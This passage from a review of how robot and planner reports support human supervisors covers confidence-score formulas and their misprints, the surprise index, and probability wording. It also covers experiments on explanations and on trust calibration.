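$$\text{GOA}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{UPM}/\text{LPM}}},\qquad \text{UPM}=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)P(z)$$

For the 60-second deadline, UPM is now 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, the ratio to LPM is 0.8, and the score is 0.69. Their label for this score is "good", even though the robot will probably be late.

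The robot cannot have calculated its score with the printed formula. UPM and LPM are never negative, so the formula can't give a score below 0.5, but the robot in the paper's demonstration reported "very bad" confidence, which requires a score under 0.25. The paper also states that the ratio ranges from negative to positive infinity, which is true only of its logarithm. With the logarithm restored, the score is 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44, or "fair".

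The 2022 formula also omits the logarithm, as well as a minus sign in the exponent and the subtraction of the threshold from the results. With the study's threshold of 0, the score from the printed formula can never be negative, and a robot that was certain to drive into a crater would report "fair" confidence. Since the version by Israelsen and colleagues includes the logarithm, both papers probably contain misprints of a formula that their software calculated correctly.

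Israelsen and colleagues include the extra 1 in the 2024 formula for ranked categories, such as "late", "on time" and "early", where a result exactly at the threshold would otherwise contribute nothing to the score. For a measured quantity, the extra 1 makes the score depend on the unit. If the designer enters the same deadline in minutes, UPM becomes 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 and LPM becomes 0.8 × 0.083 = 0.067. Even with the logarithm, the score is then 0.79, which gives the robot "very good" confidence although it is late four times in five. Without the extra 1, the score is 0.43 in any unit.

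The two studies also draw the lines between labels in different places. The table converts the 2022 ranges to the scale of 2024.

| Label | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | below 0.125 | below 0.25 |
| Bad | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| Fair | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Good | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Very good | 0.875 and above | 0.75 and above |

A forecast that scores 0.8 is "good" by the first set and "very good" by the second.

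### Noticing that a forecast is out of date

A robot that assesses its chances of success before it sets off cannot account for later changes, such as boxes stacked in the corridor. It could repeat the assessment throughout the trip, but each one requires a new set of simulations. Conlon and colleagues' 2024 method repeats the assessment only when something unexpected happens.

The first simulations predict where the robot should be at each moment. Once a second, the program compares the real position with that prediction by means of the surprise index, the total probability of everything less likely than what the robot observed:

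$$SI(e)=\int_{\pi(i)<\pi(e)}\pi(i)\,di$$

Here *e* is the observation and π is the predicted distribution. The index falls from 1 towards 0 as the observation becomes more surprising. If the simulations predict that the robot will be 10 metres along the corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, an actual position of 11 metres gives an index of 0.32 and 12 metres gives 0.05. The program calculates an index for each quantity the designer chose to monitor and takes the lowest. If that falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the trip from its present position, using whatever it has learned about obstacles, and reports a new assessment.

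Conlon and colleagues first tested whether the index responds to surprises. They ran 20 trips in each of three conditions in simulation, then repeated them with a real wheeled robot, using sandbags as rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle.

| Condition | Average index, simulation | Average index, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the robot's model includes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
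| Blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index fell in both settings when the model was wrong, though by less on the real robot.

They then simulated trips with both hazards at seven trigger levels. Higher levels led to more reassessments, smaller errors (a correlation of −0.75 with trigger level) and more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). Checking the index took about 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds on average. The robot's deadline was 60 seconds, but computing time did not count towards it in these tests.

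This experiment measured error against an assessment that the same simulator repeated at every step, so the results show that occasional reassessment can stay close to constant reassessment. To know how far to trust a "good" confidence label, a supervisor would also need to know how often robots with that label arrive on time, which these results do not show.

Each assessment also rested on only ten simulated runs. If the delivery robot assessed its chance of avoiding collisions this way, about 35% of its assessments of route A would include no collisions, despite the 10% risk. LPM would then be zero and the score would be the highest possible. The same would happen in about 82% of assessments of route B, which has a 2% risk. The 2022 study used 100 runs per task. With that many runs, at least one collision would almost always occur on route A, but about 13% of assessments of route B would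 still include none.

In a final demonstration, a person supervised the real robot on ten trips. Each time, a box appeared in its path, the robot stopped, and the gap between its actual and predicted positions grew until the index fell below 0.05. The robot then simulated the rest of the trip with the box included and reported "very bad" confidence. The supervisor steered it round the box and handed back control. After another reassessment, the robot reported "very good" confidence and drove to the goal. The supervisor was Conlon, the paper's first author, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together but not whether anyone else would make better decisions with them.

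The robot could include the box in its new forecast because the researchers had put a machine-readable tag on the box. A robot that cannot recognise the obstacle delaying it will detect that its forecast was wrong, but it will make the next one from the same faulty map. It may also fail to detect the error. If the boxes in the corridor narrow the delivery robot's path without slowing it down, its position will match the prediction at every check, and it will keep reporting a 2% risk of collision even though the boxes have raised the risk.

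## Should the report use words, numbers or both?

The designer of a planner chooses what to report, such as a utility or an expected outcome, separately from whether to report it in words or figures. A report in human terms can therefore use numbers, though people often assume it has to avoid them. For example, "a 2% chance of a collision" describes something a supervisor might see happen. Putting a utility into words does not turn it into a description of an outcome.

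| Content | In figures | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Route B is worth 86.6 points. | Route B has a high score. |
| Outcome | There is a 2% chance of a collision. | A collision is very unlikely. |

Most of the evidence on wording comes from forecasts by people and institutions, such as climate scientists, drug regulators and intelligence analysts. Two experiments with planners did not isolate the effect of wording. Cruz and colleagues varied the content but used numbers throughout, comparing Q-values with percentages. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill gave some participants a simulated robot's confidence as a percentage and others a description in words of what its sensors had detected, so the groups differed in both content and wording. The review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) lists the effect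 of AI forecasts on people's preferences for words or numbers as an open question.

### How people read "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand these words as intended. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and another could click to see the official definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside every term.

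| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate without ranges in the text | Median estimate with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numerical ranges, the median reader made no distinction between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Including the ranges in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the official definitions only from 53% to 41%.

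Some of the sentences were awkward. One stated that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent, and a reader who lost track of the negatives would give a number that was much too high. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so confusing grammar is probably not the main cause.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a larger study with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding ranges helped. The official definitions were part of the problem. Budescu's team based new definitions on what American participants meant by the same words in daily life, then tested them on Australian and British answers. About 40% of the answers agreed with the new definitions,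 compared with 26% for the official ones. A designer could run a similar survey before choosing the boundaries for a planner's confidence labels, but many supervisors would still misread the labels.

A separate key is unlikely to solve this. *Verbal probabilities*, an experiment with 924 people, compared three ways of showing what intelligence analysts mean by their terms: a linked table, a pop-up note and a range in brackets. According to Dhami and Mandel, only about half of participants used the tables and pop-ups.

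Readers' estimates also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 54% of users and 53% of professional forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less when asked for a frequency. Only 16% of users did so when asked for a degree of certainty, and 18% when asked for a percentage chance. The exact figures from any one experiment therefore deserve some caution. It is better established that the meanings vary widely, even for a single person. Dhami and Mandel cite physicians for whom "possible" covered 63 percentage points.

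### A 2% risk can be "common"

In guidelines from 1998, the European Commission told drug makers to call a side effect "common" if it affected between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and "rare" if it affected between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of ten randomised trials of leaflets with these terms. People who read "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read a number, and those who read "rare" estimated it about 10 points higher. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins, in which the average estimate was 18% for "rare" and 2.1% for the equivalent number.

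Even in the groups that received a number, only 9% to 50% of participants gave the correct probability afterwards. People who read words also said they were less likely to take the drug than people who read numbers did. Nearly all the trials used imaginary treatments, however, so they do not show what patients would do with a real prescription.

Route B's 2% collision risk is "common" under the drug guidelines but "very unlikely" under the IPCC's definitions. A designer could cite an official standard for either term, and the two terms would give a supervisor opposite impressions of the same robot. Calling collisions "rare" would not solve this problem. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that includes 24 studies of what such terms mean to people, found that "rare" suggested a 10% risk on average, which is the risk on route A.

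### How wording steers a decision

Two phrases can describe the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes. "There is a small chance of a collision" makes a reader think of the collision, while "a collision is unlikely" makes them think of a trip without one. Dhami and Mandel call this property directionality. In research they reviewed on climate risks, people took more precautions when the phrase drew attention to the harmful event, and more of those precautions turned out to be unnecessary. Likewise, a supervisor might send an escort with the robot after reading the first phrase but load the robot with glassware after reading the second.

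"Unlikely" can also suggest something that never happens. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people used the word for outcomes at or beyond the end of the range of possible results. If route B's trips take between 11 and 16 minutes, people would tend to complete "the trip is unlikely to take..." with 16 minutes or more. A supervisor who uses the word this way may read that a 15-minute trip is unlikely and plan as if it were impossible.

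Numbers can sway people too, depending on whether they frame the same fact as a gain (98% of trips avoid a collision) or a loss (2% have one). *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on how people use single probabilities about health. Most of the evidence was weak or insufficient, but one of the few better-supported findings was that framing strongly affects risky choices. The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, adds that framing changes how people perceive a probability and feel about it.

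Framing also changes how different two plans appear. Route B is only 9% more likely than route A to avoid a collision, but route A is five times as likely to have one. Both comparisons are correct, and a designer can avoid favouring either frame by reporting that 2 in 100 trips on route B end in a collision and 98 do not.

### Labels for good and bad

A supervisor may understand "13 minutes" and still not know whether that is slow for the building. Hsee's dictionary buyers had the same difficulty with the number of entries. One remedy is to put an evaluative label, such as "poor" or "good", beside the figure. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2008), in *Bringing Meaning to Numbers*, presented four studies of such labels in health decisions. In the journal article that followed, *Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009), they report that adding boundary lines and labels to graphs led people to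 use figures on the quality of care more. Participants with weaker number skills also relied less on feelings unrelated to the choice.

A label that leads people to make more use of a figure is an improvement only if the label is sound. Route B counts as slow if the designer sets the threshold for "slow" at 12 minutes, but not if it is set at 15. The supervisor may therefore judge route B unfavorably because of a threshold that somebody picked for convenience. Outcome assessment reduces this risk by letting the user set the threshold.

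*“R” you getting this?*, a paper on public understanding of infection figures, distinguishes labels for the size of a risk ("this is a low risk") from labels for how good or bad the consequences are ("this is good"). A designer can check a size label against the building's records, but whether a risk is good or bad depends on what the supervisor cares about, so a 2% risk might be good for parcels and bad for blood samples.

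### Reasons to prefer words

Early research found that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers, which Dhami and Mandel describe as a "preference paradox". A later paper, *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, questions whether speakers prefer words. The evidence on receivers is mixed. Participants in the drug trials were more satisfied with numbers by about half a point on a six-point scale, but Wang and colleagues cite a medical study whose participants preferred words. A supervisor's satisfaction with a format is also a poor guide to whether they have understood the forecast.

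People use words partly because they find them easier and more natural than numbers. This is a weaker reason for a planner's report, because the planner has already calculated a number, such as 0.02 for the delivery robot. A doctor, by contrast, has to turn a hunch into a percentage, and a language model may express its confidence directly in words. Replacing 0.02 with "very unlikely" loses information. Words may still be better when a supervisor has only a moment to look, and Dhami and Mandel accept that words are good enough for most everyday conversation.

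Avoiding false precision is a better reason to use words, although numbers can do this too. Budescu and colleagues argue that a forecast should be as precise as its evidence. A planner that has simulated only ten trips has too little evidence for an exact percentage, but it could report "no collisions in 10 simulated trips" or give a range. In the IPCC experiment, participants who saw narrower ranges beside the terms gave narrower ranges themselves. For "very likely", the typical width fell from 23 percentage points to 11.

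Ranges also have drawbacks. Dhami and Mandel report that some readers take the upper end to be the correct value, while others base their decision on the lower end. In one study, nearly half of the people who received a range waited for more information, even though they also had a best estimate and waiting was costly. The same delay would be a problem for a supervisor who has to decide quickly whether to take control.

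There is little evidence that using words helps readers who are not good with numbers. Dhami and Mandel found that people with better number skills also interpret probability words more consistently with official definitions, so words do not remove their advantage. Simple figures help everyone more than vague terms do. In one large study that Ancker and colleagues rate as highly credible, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and each extra decimal place made recall worse. People also calculate better with rates that have the same denominator, so "2 in 100 and 10 in 100" is better than "1 in 50 and 1 in 10".

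### Reasons to prefer numbers

Numbers let a supervisor combine forecasts. The chance of at least one collision in ten separate trips is about 18% by route B and 65% by route A. A supervisor couldn't work this out from "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Dhami and Mandel report that people average and multiply probabilities less accurately, and guess more often, when the probabilities are given in words.

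Numbers also let the supervisor check a forecast later. If route B's risk is 2%, about 10 trips in 500 should end in a collision. If the log shows 25, something is wrong with the robot or its map. If the report had said only "very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, which allows up to 49 collisions in 500 trips, the supervisor could not use those 25 to fault the forecast.

After the failures that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, nearly all intelligence agencies adopted standard terms for probability instead of numbers (Dhami and Mandel, 2021, *Words or numbers?*). In a later review, Dhami and Mandel note that some analysts have since used precise figures, which lets their organisations measure accuracy and give feedback.

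A single bad result can also hurt a forecaster's credibility more if the forecast was in words. When an event happened despite a low forecast, people thought less of a forecaster who had called it "unlikely" than of one who had given it a 20% chance. Stating a 20% chance makes it clearer to readers that the event can happen.

### Combining them

Budescu recommends that the IPCC always use words and numerical ranges together, while Dhami and Mandel favour precise numbers for important decisions. Their evidence conflicts less than their advice, because they start from different points. Budescu's experiments started with words, and adding numbers made readers more accurate. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* also found that words alone produced higher and less accurate estimates than words with numbers.

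The benefit of adding a word to a number is less clear. Büchter and colleagues found signs that the word weakens the effect of the number, but these came from a single trial and an unplanned analysis. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found two studies that compared the combination with numbers alone. One had mixed results, and the other found no evidence that the added words raised people's expectations of side effects. Direct comparisons are scarce in general, and only 6 of the 218 findings in the first review by Ancker and colleagues compared numbers with words.

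If the designer wants both, the number should come first. In the experiments on "unlikely", the word encouraged people to think of extreme outcomes when it came before the number, but not when it came after. Dhami and Mandel also report that forecasters lost more credibility after a mistake if they had put the word first.

The delivery robot could report its choice in any of these forms:

| Wording | Report |
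|---|---|
| Words | Route B is slower than route A, but a collision is less likely. It avoids private offices, and route A does not. |
| Numbers | Route B: 13 minutes, 2 collisions per 100 trips, 0 private offices. Route A: 8 minutes, 10 collisions per 100 trips, 2 private offices. |
| Both | Route B takes 13 minutes, 5 more than route A. It has 2 collisions per 100 trips (low for this building), compared with 10 on route A. It crosses no private offices, and route A crosses 2. |

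A night-shift supervisor can tell from the version in words that the robot is avoiding empty offices, and can then change the goal. A supervisor who is allowed to send glassware only on routes with a collision risk below 5% needs the numbers, which also show that ten deliveries by route B would take 50 minutes longer than by route A. A new supervisor might not know whether 2 collisions in 100 trips is normal, so the label "low for this building" helps, provided the designer has based it on the building's records. Someone who approves fifty deliveries a day will already know and doesn't need the label.

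## Do people understand a planner better from reported outcomes?

A supervisor can find a report clear and helpful and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In some experiments on planners' explanations, people reported how useful an explanation seemed or how well they felt they understood it. In others, they did a task they could get wrong, such as predicting a robot's next move or deciding whether its plan suited a list of priorities. The two kinds of measurement sometimes give different results.

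### Ratings of Q-values and chances of success

Cruz and colleagues compared utilities and outcomes most directly. They recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and excluded 45 who finished in under five minutes. For each of eight robot actions, the remaining 183 saw pictures or video of the scene before and after, read the robot's answer to a question about what it had done, and rated the answer's usefulness from 0 to 10. Each answer gave either a Q-value or a probability of success, chosen at random.

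The 84 non-experts, who rated their knowledge of machine learning from 0 to 2 out of 10, gave Q-values an average score of 1.94 and chances of success 7.56. The 22 experts, who rated their knowledge at 8 or more, gave Q-values 7.33 and chances of success 8.36. The averages also varied with the question the robot was answering.

| Group | Question to the robot | Q-value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
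| Non-experts | Why did you do that? | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| Non-experts | Why didn't you do something else? | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| Experts | Why did you do that? | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| Experts | Why didn't you do something else? | 7.26 | 8.15 |

Non-experts gave higher ratings when the answer compared two actions. However, the two questions were about different actions, and two of the four comparisons were between a high chance of success and a 0% chance, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the comparison itself.

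The paper tests whether each set of ratings differs significantly from 5, the middle of the scale, but doesn't test the two formats against each other. For the participants as a whole, the two must still differ, because in all eight cases the ratings of Q-values were significantly below 5 and the ratings of chances of success were significantly above it. The experts' one-point gap is less certain, because it comes from only 22 people and wasn't tested directly.

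One pair of answers suggests that non-experts were missing the event that a Q-value refers to. Both answers described the robot's last move, just before the end of one task. One said the move had a Q-value of 1, and the other said it had a 100% chance of reaching the table. The two numbers are equal, but participants rated the Q-value answer below the middle of the scale and the answer that named the event above it.

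A high rating does not mean that the information was correct. The 55.1% reported as the robot arm's chance of completing its task was probably its chance of failing, yet participants rated that answer well above the middle of the scale. They had no reason to notice a mistake, because they never had to use the figure. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that participants only looked at the tasks without performing them. The researchers did not measure trust, but planned to do so in later work with questions that test comprehension.

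### What people say they understand

Khan and colleagues showed 37 students three recommendations each from their course-advising program, which gave 111 responses. In 59% of the responses, the student understood the explanation without needing anything else. In 76%, the student believed it was accurate, and in 71%, the student said it provided extra information that helped with the decision.

These students read plainer wording than the program's published examples use. A sample from the study in Poupart, Khan and Black (2010), *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, gives an "about 79% chance" of completing six electives, where the published template would give "about 0.79 times". The results are therefore little evidence of how well a caregiver would understand the 12.71 expected occasions of no prompt in the handwashing example.

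Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 responses, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those. Changing their minds was a good result only if the recommended courses were right for those nine students, which nobody checked. Most of the others wanted the program to consider something its model left out, such as their interests, their career plans or how difficult a course was. Explaining the existing model could not have settled that disagreement, though it did help reveal it.

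The students also read two explanations in the style of a human adviser, and 65% found these easier to understand. When Khan and colleagues asked which they found most convincing, 57% chose both kinds together, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the program's alone. The advisers drew on their knowledge of particular courses, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of content and style. No group received a recommendation without an explanation, or with only its utility value, so the study cannot show how much the explanations added.

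Many of the students who wanted more information asked for the same figures for other courses. They also wanted to know why the recommended pair was better than the pair they preferred. The researchers later extended the program to answer this by filling in the same sentences for the student's own choice.

In another study of preference, Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations for an agent crossing their small grid, and asked which one helped them more to understand its behaviour. People again preferred explanations with plenty of information, covering the agent's whole strategy instead of its next action. The researchers point out that the best next action in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. They did not test whether anyone's understanding had improved.

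Chen and colleagues asked 100 people to rate seven kinds of explanation for a robot's route on each of three maps. Ratings of understanding rose when a sentence about a move also gave a reason for it. They fell when the explanation covered only the critical moves, those where the choice affects the result. People spent less time on this shorter version, but when they had to choose, 58% preferred the full list of moves and 26% the shorter one.

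The shorter version included a statement that all other decisions led to equivalent routes, so it omitted nothing that affected the result. Chen's team suggest that the full list may have looked better supported. If they are right, programs that look for the shortest sufficient explanation, as Khan's does, will tend to produce reports that readers find incomplete. In 69% of responses to Khan's program, the student wanted more than the explanation contained, although mostly because the model left out things they cared about.

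Chen and colleagues predicted that an explanation combining reasons with a selection of critical moves would increase understanding, but it did not, even though their abstract claims a gain for contrastive explanations in general. The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The analysis treats 2,100 ratings as independent, but they came from only 100 people, and someone who gives one generous rating is likely to give others.

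### Judging whether a plan is suitable

Whether a supervisor should approve a plan depends on the supervisor's priorities, which a researcher usually doesn't know. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore gave participants their priorities as a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel. Each participant saw a map of a building, the robot's proposed route, and the route's expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. They decided whether this was the best route at those prices. The robot had planned with the same prices in half of the scenarios and with different prices in the rest, so in those a better route existed.

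The researchers recruited 106 people who had passed a test on applying the prices, and kept the 99 who gave valid answers. Each judged three plans. The 49 people in the control group saw only the outcomes of the robot's plan. The other 50 saw the same outcomes plus one to three alternative routes and an explanation of what each would gain and lose. Since both groups saw the outcomes, the experiment tests only the effect of adding a comparison and cannot show whether outcomes work better than a utility value.

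Seeing alternatives raised the odds of a correct answer 3.8 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Sukkerd and colleagues describe these participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the result. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they rise faster than the chance of being right. The coefficients of their statistical model give these percentages for a typical participant and question:

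| | Plan suits the priorities | Plan does not suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of the plan only | 68% correct | 44% correct |
| Outcomes and alternatives | 89% correct | 75% correct |

The improvement is still large, and it is larger for unsuitable plans, the ones a supervisor most needs to catch. People who saw only an unsuitable plan's outcomes did slightly worse than chance. This fits Hsee's findings about figures shown with nothing to compare them to.

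Participants could not rely on their confidence to detect their mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 4, the control group's confidence averaged about 2.8 whether or not the plan suited the priorities. Seeing alternatives raised confidence by 0.42 points (interval 0.09 to 0.74). Accuracy rose too, which makes the higher confidence less of a concern. The researchers also combined confidence and accuracy into a score from −4 (completely confident and wrong) to +4 (completely confident and right). Seeing alternatives raised this score by 1.72 points.

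The delivery robot example shows why seeing the alternatives made the task easier. Suppose the list of prices is $1 for a minute, $20 for a collision and nothing for crossing an office. Route B then costs $13.40. A participant cannot tell from this figure whether a cheaper route exists, but can once they see that route A costs $10, without understanding how the robot made its decision. The experiment therefore measured whether people could judge a plan, as a supervisor needs to do before approving it, but not whether they could work out which of the robot's penalties to change.

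People can also reach the wrong answer if the list of alternatives omits a compromise such as route E. If crossing an office costs $2, route E would cost $12.80, less than route B's $13.40 or route A's $14, but a participant who saw only routes A and B would approve route B. Such omissions may explain some of the errors among people who saw alternatives.

Outside an experiment, supervisors rarely have a list of prices. While reading the report, they have to decide how many minutes an undisturbed office is worth, and they may be less consistent than participants who could use a calculator. The benefit of seeing alternatives might then be smaller. It could also be greater, because a real choice between routes can help people discover what they care about.

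### Comparisons that rely on memory

Sukkerd's participants could see both plans. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested comparisons with behaviour that people had to remember. Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays where she is if something blocks her way. Participants then used a decision tree, a branching diagram of questions with an answer at the end of each branch, to predict a different agent's next move.

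The complete version of the tree gave a move at the end of every branch. The contrastive version gave a move only where the agent differed from Alice, and otherwise referred the reader to her rule. The smaller trees had four or five endings, and the larger ones had nine or ten. Of the 87 people who took part, the researchers excluded 36 who could not answer the practice questions correctly within two tries.

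| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | neither |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | neither |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | complete |

No difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and expected most of the effect to appear in the time people took. The contrastive tree was never significantly faster, even when it was about half the size of the complete one. People also found the complete tree easier whenever it was small.

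Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because 98% of participants applied Alice's rule correctly in a check halfway through. They still had an extra step to do each time the tree referred back to her rule. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this mental effort as one possible cause, and expect that contrast might help when a complete explanation is too big to follow.

These trees described an agent's moves rather than their outcomes, so they do not contradict the benefit that Sukkerd's team found. They do suggest including both figures in an outcome report, as in "13 minutes, compared with 8 by route A." "Five minutes slower than the usual route" is short, but the supervisor has to remember how long the usual route takes.

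### Seeing the parts of a value

Splitting a utility into parts may help people even when the parts are still in points. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* divided participants into four groups. One saw bars for each type of reward, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a scene that most affect an agent's choice. The researchers scored each participant's mental model, or idea of how the agent works.

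People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps had significantly better mental models than people who saw neither explanation (*F* = 8.369, *p* = 0.005). The difference between these two groups explains about 12% of the variation in their scores, so people also differed a great deal for other reasons. To find out which explanation was responsible, the researchers compared everyone who had seen the reward bars with everyone who had not, and found a significant difference. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.086).

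Each bar represents a separate type of reward, so the bars give the reader some of the information that a total hides. No group saw the same parts in natural units, such as minutes or number of collisions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have learned more from those.

Amitai and colleagues tested reward bars alongside their COViz videos of the agent's second-best action. Participants understood agents' preferences significantly better when they saw both the bars and the videos.

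### The explanation people preferred was not the most useful

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, measured preference and understanding in the same people. Their 231 participants watched four short videos of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and predicted what it would do next. They then answered the same questions, this time with an explanation of the rules the car follows.

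Each group's explanation contained the same rules in a different format: a decision tree, a basic text, a simplified text with easier wording and better layout, or computer code. Any consistent difference between the groups should therefore come from the format.

Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the code, but people who used the tree made better predictions. They got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Participants rated the code the hardest format to use, yet it also beat the simplified text on a measure of how much people's predictions had improved, weighted by their confidence. A designer who chose a format by its usefulness ratings would have picked one that helped people less.

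The researchers also rewrote the basic text to make it easier to follow, but the simplified version did worse than the tree by about as much as the original did. This suggests that designers who rely on their own judgement may misjudge what helps readers.

The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller for people with little background in computer science. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any background in computer science, and they assessed it themselves, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The difference is still a reason to test a report on people like its future readers. Cruz and colleagues found that ratings of Q-values differed even more by experience.

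Some participants watched an introductory video in which the car reached a finishing line, while others watched it crash, although it followed the same rules in both. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system afterwards, but their predictions improved by about as much as those of the other group. Participants' reported trust in the system did not differ significantly between the four formats.

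The tree may have done well because it suits the task of predicting the car's next move. A reader follows one branch of the tree, but has to search a paragraph of text for the relevant rule. A supervisor choosing between two routes needs to compare the same few quantities for each route, and a small table may suit that better than a tree or a paragraph. Tambwekar and Gombolay did not test tables, and their explanations covered the car's rules instead of its expected outcomes.

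None of these experiments showed utilities to one group and outcomes to another, then tested what each group understood. A test using the delivery robot could show one group only route B's value, another its expected outcomes, and a third those outcomes beside route A's. Researchers could then ask whether the parcel will arrive within ten minutes, whether the robot may carry glassware if the limit is a 5% risk, and whether a faster route exists. People who saw only the value would have to guess all three answers, and those who saw only route B's outcomes would have to guess whether a faster route exists. The results would tell us most about how often people make mistakes when they have the information they need.

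## Do such reports make trust match the planner's ability?

Suppose the delivery robot plans 100 trips and 20 of the plans are bad. One supervisor approves 80 plans at random, and another approves exactly the 80 good ones. Both rely on the robot equally often, but the first would on average approve 16 bad plans and reject 16 good ones. Researchers could not distinguish these supervisors if they recorded only how often people relied on the robot or how much they said they trusted it.

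A test of whether trust matches the planner's ability needs a planner that is sometimes wrong, and separate records of what people do when it is right and when it is wrong. If the planner never makes mistakes, any report that makes people rely on it more will look like a success.

Researchers often analyse such records with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell good from bad from how readily they say yes. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of good plans that people accept, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of bad plans they accept. The correct rejection rate is the remaining share of bad plans, 1 − *F*. Two measures follow from these rates:

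$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 for someone who accepts good and bad plans equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling good plans from bad ones. Bias, *c*, is negative for someone who leans towards accepting. The supervisor who approves 80% of plans at random has a sensitivity of 0 and a bias of −0.84. If a persuasive report leads her to approve 90% at random, her bias moves to −1.28, but her sensitivity stays at 0.

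Bad plans are harder to identify outside an experiment. A trip with a 2% collision risk may have been worth approving even if it ended in a collision. Most of the experiments below avoid this difficulty by giving every decision a right answer.

### Confidence labels for a robot among craters

Conlon and colleagues tested outcome assessment labels, from "very bad" to "very good", on 155 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person had to get a simulated robot across a grid containing obstacles, debris and craters, most of it hidden until the robot came close. They could switch at any time between steering the robot and letting it drive itself. Debris disturbed the robot's steering only when it was driving itself, while a crater ended the task in failure whoever was driving.

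Participants did some tasks with a label above the map and some without. One group saw informed labels, which the robot worked out by simulating the task. The other group saw labels that a program picked at random. The robots also differed in ability. Some followed their policy at every step, and others moved at random about half the time.

Teams failed less often with informed labels than with no labels. Conlon and colleagues call this effect moderate, reporting a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their chi-square statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives about 0.15. The test also treats each person's tasks as independent evidence, a weakness it shares with Chen's study of route explanations. People abandoned more tasks when they saw a label, which is sensible if a task is hopeless, but some of the reduction in failures may have come from these abandoned tasks, in which the robot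 never reached the goal.

Self-reported trust hardly changed. Informed labels slightly raised ratings of the robot's capability and reliability, but neither increase was significant (*p* = 0.06 and 0.25). People rated robots that drove well about one standard deviation higher than robots that drove erratically, a much larger effect than that of the labels.

The record of who was driving gives a different picture. Conlon and colleagues measured it with the control proportion:

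$$\frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}$$

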